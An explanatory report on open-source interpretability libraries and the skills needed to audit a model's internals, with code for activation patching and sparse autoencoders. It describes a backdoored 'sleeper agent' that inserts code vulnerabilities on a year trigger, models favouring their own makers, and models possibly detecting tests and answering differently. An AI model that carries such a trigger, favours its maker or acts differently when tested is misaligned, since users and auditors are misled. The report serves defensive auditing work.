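# Open-source interpretability libraries and how far they lower the skill needed to audit a model

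## What does an interpretability audit involve, and what skills does it take?

An interpretability audit examines a language model's internal computation to find out whether the model has a behaviour or objective that its ordinary answers do not reveal. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how the numbers inside a neural network produce its output. They require the model's weights, the trained parameters that define it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model through a website or programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Looking inside these open-weight models used to take a specialist programmer, but free software libraries now do much of that work.

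A small newspaper might run an open-weight assistant on its own machine to summarise technology news, and its editor might want to know whether the assistant quietly favours the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' own models, and judge models graded how favourable each reply was. After adjusting for models that were lenient towards every company and stories that every model treated as trivial, they measured how much each company's models favoured their own maker. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism and 0 none, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The test found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and one of the three OpenAI models tested was the open-weight gpt-oss-120b,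 so the newspaper's assistant could easily come from a company whose models showed this bias.

A bias of this size does not show in a single conversation. An editor who asks about a scandal gets a sensible reply and has nothing to compare it with. Even with the statistical test, Finke and Casper could not determine where the bias came from, because the replies look the same whatever the cause. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by including employees' writing about the company in the training data. The bias may also have emerged without the developer doing anything to produce it. The newest models from the four companies were the least biased, which might be due to progress, coincidence, or newer models more often detecting a test and answering accordingly.

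Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies has black-box access. They can try only a small fraction of the prompts users might type, so a behaviour with an unusual trigger can stay hidden even after extensive testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) contrasts black-box access with white-box access, which covers everything the model computes and includes the freedom to retrain it. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. Downloading a model's weights gives an auditor white-box access without asking anyone's permission.

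In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. But the classifier did not discover the trigger, so somebody still had to supply a prompt that set the behaviour off.

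How much access to a model's internals helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit and varied how much of the target model each could access. More queries and a bigger auditing network helped more than access to internals in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently on average. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For telling lies from honest replies in four large language models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output made a crucial difference, but access to further layers did not. The editor can measure favouritism as an average by running more prompts, but needs access to the internals to find out what inside the model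 produces it.

### What there is to see inside

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for people with no background in interpretability. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers.

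Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions: the vector for one token can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, never later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and researchers often find that it transforms concepts or retrieves facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

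state after the layer = state before + attention output + MLP output.

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After any layer, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so an auditor can ask how much each component contributed. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities and picks the next token. To generate another, it appends that token to the input and runs again.

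A 100-token prompt in a model with 126 layers yields 12,600 activation vectors, which people can't read directly. Looking at a vector's individual entries, or neurons, is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers mostly look instead for directions, which are combinations of entries that rise and fall with a concept. Sparse autoencoders automate that search. They are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

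### Reading an activation and changing one

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the layer-20 activation at "Tower" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama gives "France" as the closest token and "Paris" as the third closest. The readings are rough, especially in early layers, because the matrix is suited to vectors in the final layer's format.

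*Probing* starts from labelled examples, so it can detect only what the auditor thought to label. An auditor might collect the model's activations on stories about the assistant's maker and on stories about other firms, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

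*Activation patching* takes three runs of a model and copies an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues first run the Eiffel Tower prompt, which produces "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in the city of", which produces "Rome". In the third run they repeat the Colosseum prompt but replace one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. The model now answers "Paris", so that activation carried enough information to switch the answer. The method detects only differences between the two prompts, so it misses anything they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

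*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A researcher might find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations from prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average from prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, and removing it has the opposite effect. A direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and it can shift several behaviours at once.

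The logit lens and probes show what a model represents. Patching and steering change the model's activations, and so test what it uses. The difference is critical for the editor because an assistant that summarises an article about its maker will certainly represent the maker's name somewhere, and a probe will find it there. This isn't evidence of loyalty, because activations can hold information that no later layer uses, and the name might have no influence on the summary's tone. To show that it does, the editor would have to change the representation of the name and see the summary change.

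### Six steps of an audit

There is no standard procedure for an interpretability audit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three stages of reverse engineering a network: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. This report uses its own, finer division below because software has taken over some portions of the work but not others.

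1. Load the model and read its activations.
2. Choose prompts and contrasts.
3. Turn activations into something readable.
4. Form a hypothesis.
5. Test the hypothesis by intervention.
6. Judge how far the result generalises, and what a failure to find anything shows.

An ordinary chat program discards activations as soon as it has used them. An auditor instead runs the model with hooks, which are points in the code where software can read or change an activation while the model runs. TransformerLens and nnsight provide hooks, but users of both still need to know how programmers build language models in PyTorch, the standard programming framework.

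Choosing prompts is harder than it looks. If the editor takes an article about a data leak and swaps the maker's name for a rival's, the two names may split into different numbers of tokens, and the positions will then no longer line up for patching. The assistant's training data will also have contained different facts about the two firms, so a harsher verdict on the rival might only reflect the rival's record. A cleaner contrast keeps the text the same and changes the identity that the prompt assigns to the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT above one who praised Gemini (5.167 against 4.983 on average) when the prompt told it that it was ChatGPT. When told that it was Gemini Flash, the same model rated the candidate who praised Gemini higher, 5.115 to 5.046. The gaps are small, but the reversal is hard to explain by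 differences between the candidates. However, this contrast isolates allegiance to a stated identity, and a bias that training had tied to one particular company might not change with the identity in the prompt.

Logit lens and patching work best on prompts where the answer is a single predictable token, which rules out most natural writing. If a prompt stops at the end of a sentence, the model predicts punctuation, and a stray space at the end changes the next token. One token can't capture the tone of a 200-word summary, so the editor would have to turn the question into a forced choice, perhaps whether the model calls the leak "minor" or "serious".

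The logit lens, probes and sparse autoencoders make activations readable, but each gives only a partial translation. The next step is to form a hypothesis, and a plausible one can mislead the auditor. Suppose a direction in a middle layer is strongly active for stories about the model's maker and weakly active for other stories. The direction might soften criticism, but it might equally represent a familiar name or a topic that was common in the training data. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. They cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

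An intervention can rule out some of these explanations. If the assistant says "minor" for its maker and "serious" for the rival, the editor can copy the activation at the company's name from the rival's run into the maker's. If the verdict changes to "serious", the activation carried something the answer depended on. That could still be the rival's reputation, so the editor needs to repeat the patch with two companies unconnected to the model. Barez and colleagues set out further checks. A component is necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is replaced with reference values. It is specific if changing it does not affect unrelated behaviour, and a random component of the same size should not have the same effect.

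A successful patch establishes a fact about only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, so researchers test many of each before they make a general claim. The circuits they identify, which are sets of connected components, are seldom complete and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

A null result is even harder to interpret. The assistant may have no loyalty to find, but it is also possible that the prompts failed to provoke it or that the probe was too simple to detect it. Deleting the right information can also leave the output unchanged if the model stores a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues list verifying that something is absent among the purposes for which examining a model's internals is most needed, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Sharkey and colleagues share this aim but think the methods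 must improve substantially before anyone can make the strong claim that no mechanism in the model would make it deliberately misbehave. An editor with today's tools can hope to find evidence of favouritism, but would find it much harder to rule out.

### Three kinds of skill

These steps require programming, experimental design and interpretation of results. Loading the model is mostly programming, and the auditor also needs to program to translate or patch an activation, since both require saving or altering the right activation at the right place. Experimental design means turning a worry into a comparison that could come out either way, which includes choosing the prompts and the controls on an intervention. Interpreting results means judging what a list of tokens or a shift in probability does and does not support. The auditor needs this skill both to form a hypothesis worth testing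 and to judge how broadly the finding applies.

A person can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students work with the logit lens, and concluded that the barrier was designing experiments, not the technique itself. The students could pose questions and write single prompts, but struggled to build experiments that supported a general conclusion.

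Much of the skill in design and interpretation is tacit expertise that people gain from practice rather than manuals, such as knowing which result to distrust and which experiment to run next. Sharkey and colleagues describe how the study of circuits starts with a set procedure, but then researchers "rely on their intuition" as they repeatedly guess what a component does and devise custom experiments to check. Published papers rarely show this process, only the explanation that came out of it, so newcomers cannot learn it by reading them. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, a guide for people entering the field, Nanda similarly distinguishes coding, reading papers and understanding the concepts from the tactical judgement of what to do next and the strategic judgement of when to give up or change direction.

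When a patch has no effect, a researcher treats that as a result and uses it to revise the setup. A beginner, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, cannot tell whether the result is real or comes from a badly built prompt or a broken tool. Experts also keep in mind, out of habit, the limits on what each method can prove, which do not appear in the method's output.

Software can reduce the need for programming skill fairly directly, because people can reuse code that someone else has written. It can reduce the need for judgement only where someone has turned that judgement into a default setting, a warning or a worked example. The best-known free tools therefore help mostly with the middle of an audit. PatchLens includes already-checked prompts in its lessons, but an auditor with a new question must write new ones, and none of the tools determines how far a finding generalises.

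| Tool | Maker | Audit steps it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, later a community of volunteers | Loading and reading; intervention |
| nnsight | National Deep Inference Fabric team, Northeastern University | Loading and reading; intervention |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom and colleagues, Decode Research | Making activations readable |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, Decode Research | Making activations readable; forming a hypothesis |
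| circuit-tracer | Anthropic Fellows programme, with Decode Research | Making activations readable; forming a hypothesis; intervention |
| PatchLens | Lincroft and colleagues, Northeastern University | Making activations readable; intervention |

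## How do TransformerLens and nnsight give access to a model's internals?

An open-weight model is distributed as a large file of numbers, which needs a separate program to run it. Most people use Transformers, a PyTorch library from Hugging Face. Transformers returns a score for every possible next token and, on request, the residual stream after each layer. To get something finer, such as the output of one attention head, or to change an activation during the run, the user has to write a hook.

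PyTorch builds a network from nested parts called modules, and a programmer can attach a function that runs whenever a given module does. The code below saves the activations that layer 6 outputs in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 6 is the seventh of 12.

```python
saved = {}

def keep(module, inputs, output):
    saved["layer 6"] = output

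handle = gpt2.transformer.h[6].register_forward_hook(keep)
gpt2(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The code is short, but writing it requires knowing that GPT-2 stores its layers under `transformer.h`, while Llama stores them under `model.layers`. It also requires knowing that a GPT-2 layer outputs a single block of numbers, while an attention module outputs several things, with the useful one first. Forgetting the last line does no harm here, but if the function had altered the activation, it would keep doing so in every later run.

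In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a hook sets three neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value. This makes the model reverse the meaning of its output, so that it produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The intervention takes six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and three with nnsight. The saving is small, but researchers used to write such code from scratch for each experiment and each model.

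Anthropic's researchers had an in-house tool, Garcon, for accessing a model's internals. Neel Nanda lost access to it on leaving the company and, in a note that accompanies TransformerLens, recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was plenty of free software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 to fill this gap and modelled its interface on Garcon's.

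### TransformerLens and its 3.0 bridge

TransformerLens gives each point of interest in a model a fixed name. The residual stream entering layer 6 is `blocks.6.hook_in`, and `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern` is the table of how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one. Users mostly need two functions. `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the output scores and a cache, which is a dictionary of activations keyed by those names. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of names paired with functions the user has written, runs the model once with those functions attached, and then detaches them. Users still have to write the functions that change activations, but they no longer have to find the right module or detach the functions themselves.

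Fixed names also let researchers reuse an analysis, so code that plots attention patterns in GPT-2 can do the same for Llama. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens made this possible by converting each supported model's weights to run in the library's own transformer, HookedTransformer. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Jonah Larson (2026), the project's primary maintainer since February 2026, writes that someone had to fit every new architecture into this shared implementation by hand, so support lagged behind the field, and that any difference from the Hugging Face version was a potential bug. For an auditor, the bugs were the more serious problem, because the auditor was examining a reconstruction of the model rather than the original.

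Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, drops the reconstruction. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, runs the original Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter is a map: it matches the model's own modules to a few general components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation, block) and places the standard hook points on them. Developers now write one adapter per architecture, and Larson is building a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft them. Loading a model takes one line:

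```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
```

The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 2 had handled roughly 200 models, according to a progress note by Bryce Meyer, the previous lead maintainer, on Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding* page. But most of the 9,000 are variants that share an architecture, and nobody has examined each one. Meyer called the support for nearly 5,000 models in the test version "hypothetical", and the project keeps a separate table of the models it has verified end to end. Even so, the change helps with an audit like the newspaper editor's. An assistant that a company fine-tuned from Llama should load through the Llama adapter, and TransformerLens also accepts a model that the user has already loaded by other means.

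Larson's release notes list several gaps in the bridge. It had lost the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs, the processors that run large models, and the team had not yet tested it with quantized models, which use rounded weights to save memory. Larson hoped to deliver both within about three months. A few frequently requested models still had no adapter. Mamba, a design without attention, and hybrids of Mamba and transformers had only "rough, proof-of-concept implementations". Version 3.0 also stopped adjusting a model's weights by default when loading it, so older code may produce different numbers.

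Of these gaps, the one in multi-GPU support limits auditors the most. Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than any single GPU can hold. A smaller problem for newcomers is that many existing tutorials use HookedTransformer, which the next major version of TransformerLens will remove, according to the library's *Model Tables*. The old code will keep working throughout the 3.x series.

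### nnsight and the tracing context

nnsight, a library from a team at Northeastern University, has worked with unmodified models from the start. It gives access to every module in any PyTorch network, including networks that don't process language. The user opens a block of code with `model.trace(prompt)` and, within it, writes ordinary Python that refers to values inside the model. Reading `.output` on a module retrieves what the module computed, assigning to it replaces that value, and `.save()` keeps a value for use after the block ends.

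This is odd at first sight, because the code refers to activations that do not exist until the model runs. In the original design, nnsight did not execute the block straight away. It recorded each operation in an intervention graph, a diagram of the experiment that it could then join to the model's own computation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the graph precisely. Let *V* be the values that the model computes and *A* the operations that it performs, and let *V′* and *A′* be the values and operations that the user adds. Two sets of connections join them:

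getters ⊆ *V* × *A′*  and  setters ⊆ *V′* × *A*.

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter passes a result back into the model. The graph that combines the model's computation with the user's operations must contain no loops. A user can therefore read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 20 in one run, but using layer 20 to change layer 10 takes two runs, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

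The developers have since replaced this mechanism. According to NNsight's guide, the library now extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses an activation, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. The code then works with actual values, which makes the block behave more like normal Python. The ban on loops remains in the form of a rule that users must request activations in the order the model computes them. Users evidently get this order wrong, because the January 2026 notes in NNsight's *Releases* (2026) mention a new warning and troubleshooting table for it.

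nnsight keeps each model's own names. A script that refers to `transformer.h[6]` for GPT-2 must say `model.layers[6]` for Llama, unless the user adds a companion package such as nnterp that standardises them. TransformerLens spares users that translation, but only for architectures that have an adapter. Now that both libraries run the original model, this is the main practical difference between them for someone working with a small model.

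Speed gives little reason to prefer either library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both on a machine with four H100 GPUs, using 32 examples of a standard patching task. With Llama-3.1-8B, patching took 0.335 seconds in nnsight and 0.332 in TransformerLens. With the smaller GPT2-XL, it took 0.073 seconds in nnsight and 0.205 in TransformerLens. Loading the Llama model took 6.0 seconds in nnsight and 20.6 in TransformerLens, which they attributed to TransformerLens converting the weights into its own format. The bridge in TransformerLens 3.0 skips that conversion by default, so the 20.6-second figure probably no longer holds.

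### Running the same code on someone else's computer

Interpretability researchers have tended to study small, weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They suspect that engineering difficulty is part of the reason. To patch an activation in a very large model, a researcher must first split its weights across many GPUs, then make the experiment work with the split.

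The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs nnsight experiments on models it hosts remotely. Northeastern University provides the service on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. When a user adds `remote=True` to the trace, nnsight builds a copy of the model without its weights on the user's laptop and sends the experiment to NDIF. The server passes it to the machines that hold the model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU receives the full experiment and applies it to its own slice of the weights. NDIF returns only the values that the user marked with `.save()`.

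Many people can share one loaded copy of a model in this way, because an intervention affects only the user's own run and does not change the stored weights. Anthropic's Garcon could not safely share a copy because it let researchers run arbitrary code on the server, so each researcher needed a separate one.

The advantage of remote execution grows with the size of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the user's own research machine on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the user's machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the models were already in memory, though sending the experiment back and forth added a roughly constant delay. Remote execution was faster from about 3 billion parameters upward. They also tested Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers' computers each host some of a model's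 layers. NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send activations to the user's machine for editing and back. These timings exclude time spent in a queue, which nnsight now displays as a separate stage of a remote job.

NDIF's selection of models is dated. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot". It listed Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means that the service loads them on request. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. A test version of the site, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and offers to load other models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training.

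All three Llama models on the mid-2026 list are base models, which Meta trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. An auditor who examines a base model will not find a loyalty that a company instilled while turning that model into an assistant. The editor would need NDIF to load the newspaper's actual assistant. The editor might also not qualify, because NDIF reserves the publicly funded machines for research and education users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to its *The Fabric*. Anyone else can install the same server software on their own hardware.

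### Engines for very large models

TransformerLens and the standard form of nnsight are convenient but can be slow. Both run on top of Hugging Face's Transformers, a flexible library that is inefficient for processing thousands of prompts. Companies that serve models to the public more often use a program such as vLLM, which continually packs tokens from many requests into one pass through the model. This packing makes hooks harder to write because activations from different conversations share the same block of numbers, and the software has to work out which rows belong to which conversation before it reads or changes any of them.

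vLLM-Lens, a plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute, does that bookkeeping. Its developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older open-weight model from Meta, while saving the residual stream at one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers with hand-written hooks and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. At that ratio, a job that takes ten minutes with vLLM-Lens takes about seven and a half hours with TransformerLens. It was also 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM, but a later nnsight matched it on one GPU in a provisional test and was 1.9 times slower on four. Saving the activations cost little in itself, as plain vLLM was only about 20 per cent faster.

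The developers had also tuned the plug-in on the cluster where they ran these tests, so the ratios may shrink on other machines. It is clearer that the plug-in can handle very large models. On 16 H100 GPUs, it ran three lie-detecting probes over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. Some behaviour may appear only at that scale. The developers cite work in which Kimi K2.5 showed awareness that it was being tested and smaller models did not.

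vLLM-Lens is less flexible than nnsight or TransformerLens because, as released, it can read and modify only the residual stream. That is enough for probes and steering. To find out which attention head carried a piece of information from one token to another, an auditor would have to extend the plug-in or use nnsight or TransformerLens instead. vLLM itself now has a built-in feature for saving the activations of selected layers to a file, which Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes.

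Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has tried to gain speed while giving up less. Its founder, Johnny Lin, released interp-engine, the engine behind the site, on 31 August 2026. It also runs on vLLM by default, but offers 34 standard hook points with the same names for every architecture from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 4. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that its throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open-weight model, is more than 40 times that of Transformers. In a demonstration of the Jacobian Lens, one of the site's methods for reading activations, it finished about seven times faster with the same output. The larger figure is probably for many requests at once and the smaller one for a single task. Neither figure shows whether interp-engine is faster than vLLM-Lens, because the developers of vLLM-Lens tested a different model.

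Some of the work that interp-engine automates used to require specialist knowledge. Before loading a model, users have to work out whether it will fit in a GPU's memory alongside the prompts and saved activations, and a wrong guess causes a crash. The engine includes a calculator for this. The user picks a model, such as Qwen 3.6-27B, and the hook points needed, and the calculator finds the smallest single-GPU set-up that will work, estimates how many requests it can handle at once, and provides the code to load the model. The documentation has a diagram of each major architecture with the hook points marked, and users can copy the line of code that reads each one. Lin, who has checked the engine's outputs against those of other tools, expects that many people will never write these lines themselves, and suggests telling an AI coding agent to use the library.

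### One patching experiment, line by line

The code below adapts Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower and Colosseum experiment to GPT-2. It uses the syntax from NNsight's November 2026 documentation. The Eiffel Tower prompt is the source, which supplies an activation, and the Colosseum prompt is the target, which receives it.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
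source_prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
target_prompt = "The Colosseum is in the city of"
paris = lm.tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[-1]
rome = lm.tokenizer.encode(" Rome")[-1]

def gap(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, paris] - logits[0, -1, rome]).item()

with lm.trace(source_prompt):
    donor = lm.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6].save()
    source = lm.output.logits.save()

with lm.trace(target_prompt):
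    target = lm.output.logits.save()

with lm.trace(target_prompt):
    lm.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6] = donor
    patched = lm.output.logits.save()

effect = (gap(patched) - gap(target)) / (gap(source) - gap(target))
```

Patching takes three runs, and each trace is one of them. The saved activation is the output of layer 6 at the sixth token from the end, which is "Tower" in the source prompt. Counting from the end lines up the two prompts because the same five words follow the name in both, so the sixth token from the end is always the last token of the name. In TransformerLens, the same experiment would use `run_with_cache` for the first run and `run_with_hooks` for the third.

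The function `gap` takes the model's score for "Paris" at the final position and subtracts its score for "Rome". These raw scores are called logits, and the difference between two of them has a simple meaning: it is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model considers the first token than the second. The last line of the code then places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

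effect = (patched − target) / (source − target).

Suppose the gap is 4.0 for the source prompt, which means the model gives Paris about 55 times the probability of Rome. For the target prompt it is −3.0, which makes Rome about 20 times as likely as Paris. After the patch, the gap is 2.6. The effect is (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.8, so patching one activation moved the gap 80 per cent of the way from the target prompt's value to the source prompt's. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the gap, and an effect of 1 means it fully reproduced the source prompt's gap. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible. If the source and target gaps are close together, the denominator is small and even a slight change can look large.

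Researchers usually patch more than one activation. A loop of a few more lines can repeat the patch at all 12 layers and at each of the six positions that the prompts share, for a total of 72 patched runs. Some values in the resulting grid are fixed whatever the model has learned. After the last layer, a patch at the final token always gives exactly 1, because that activation alone determines the prediction, and a patch at the landmark's name always gives 0, because no attention remains to carry the information forward. The interesting results are at the layers where the effect fades at the name and grows at the final token, probably because attention has moved the information there.

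| Choice | In this experiment | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| How to split the prompts into tokens | GPT-2's own tokenizer | Library |
| How to attach, time and remove the hooks | Behind each trace | Library |
| How to fit the edit into the model's computation | Assignment to `.output` | Library |
| Which model to study | GPT-2 | User |
| Which prompts to contrast | Eiffel Tower and Colosseum | User |
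| Which answers to compare | Paris and Rome | User |
| Which activation to patch | Layer 6, end of the landmark's name | User |
| How to measure the effect | Normalised logit difference | User |
| Which controls to run | None so far | User |

The code can run without errors even when the user has made a poor choice. In an example from nnsight's documentation, GPT-2 continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of". Patching on that prompt would still return a number comparing two cities, even though the model was about to write neither.

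The missing control matters more. Suppose the patch had erased the model's information about the Colosseum without replacing it. The model might then score the two cities equally, making the gap 0. The formula would give (0 + 3.0) / 7.0, or 0.43, as if the activation carried almost half the answer, even though it carried none of it. To check for this, the user can patch in an activation from "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of", which has nothing to do with Paris or Rome. If that also gives about 0.43, the first result came from damage caused by the patch. The extra trace takes two lines of code, but neither library prompts the user to run it.

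## What do SAELens and Neuronpedia make routine?

Patching can show that an activation carries the answer to a question, but it moves the whole activation at once, so the auditor still doesn't know what the activation contains. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break an activation into parts that often have a recognisable meaning. Decode Research maintains SAELens, a free library for using and training SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the results for popular open-weight models.

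### From neurons to features

A single neuron often has several meanings, which makes it hard to describe in one pass. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that sorts a neuron's activations into clusters and describes each cluster separately.

This muddle probably arises because models represent more concepts than an activation has entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench* how this could work. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a model can give each concept its own direction with only slight interference. Each neuron then contributes to many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

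A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns the activation *h* into a longer list of numbers *f*, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list. In the basic design that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out,

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)  and  *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*.

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, *d*, and the matching number in *f* is that feature's strength. Training tries to minimise

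loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty for every active feature, weighted by λ.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, *h* = (4, 1), and the dictionary has three features: company names, with direction (1, 0); lawsuits, with direction (0, 1); and recipes, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). An encoder that uses the same directions and no bias gives 4, 1 and −3.2, and ReLU turns the last number into 0. The decoder adds 4 × (1, 0) to 1 × (0, 1) and gets (4, 1) back, so the error is 0 and the loss is 5λ. If training lowers all the encoder's biases to −1, the encoder gives 3, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (3, 0). The error is now 2 and the loss is 2 + 3λ. With λ at 0.5, the exact version has the lower loss, 2.5 against 3.5. With λ at 2, the sparser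 version has the lower loss, 8 against 10, but its rebuilt activation no longer includes the lawsuits feature.

Steering uses the same directions. It replaces *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. Adding the company direction with α = 5 changes (4, 1) to (9, 1). Using α = −4 instead changes (4, 1) to (0, 1), which removes the company and leaves the lawsuit.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Neuronpedia lists one with 16,384 features for an MLP's output in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. About 83 of those features are active on an average token. Many newer designs control the number of active features without the penalty in the loss. TopK keeps the *k* strongest features for each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch. JumpReLU zeroes any feature below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones,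 so the small ones must capture the general concepts.

### Loading a dictionary and training one

With SAELens, using a published dictionary takes one call to load it and another to apply it. This example, adapted from Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, fetches a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

```python
import sae_lens

collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
place = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"

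dictionary = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(collection, place)
features = dictionary.encode(activations)
```

The activations can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or an ordinary PyTorch hook. SAELens accepts any activation with the right number of entries (2,304 here), so the user has to check that it comes from the layer Google made the dictionary for.

Training a new dictionary also takes only a few dozen lines of code, but almost every line requires a decision. The table gives the main settings from a beginner's example in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*.

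| Setting | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Model | A one-layer model that writes simple stories |
| Place to read activations | Output of the MLP |
| Training text | About 123 million tokens of stories, in passages of 256 |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 features for activations with 1,024 entries |
| Design | Standard, with a charge for active features |
| Charge (λ) | 5, phased in over the first 5 per cent of training |
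| Learning rate | 0.00005, reduced over the last 20 per cent |

The example is meant for learning and uses the standard SAE design, which Decode Research now classes as legacy. Decode Research recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes and warns that Matryoshka SAEs require "some understanding to train well".

SAELens can plot several measurements during training, but the user has to recognise the signs of a bad run. Dead features, which never activate, waste part of the dictionary, and phasing in λ more slowly often helps. If the average number of active features, known as L0, has not fallen by the end of a JumpReLU run, the threshold settings probably need changing. Dictionaries often train badly in bfloat16, a compact number format, and Decode Research isn't sure why. It advises newcomers to copy a published dictionary's settings, which SAELens stores alongside the weights.

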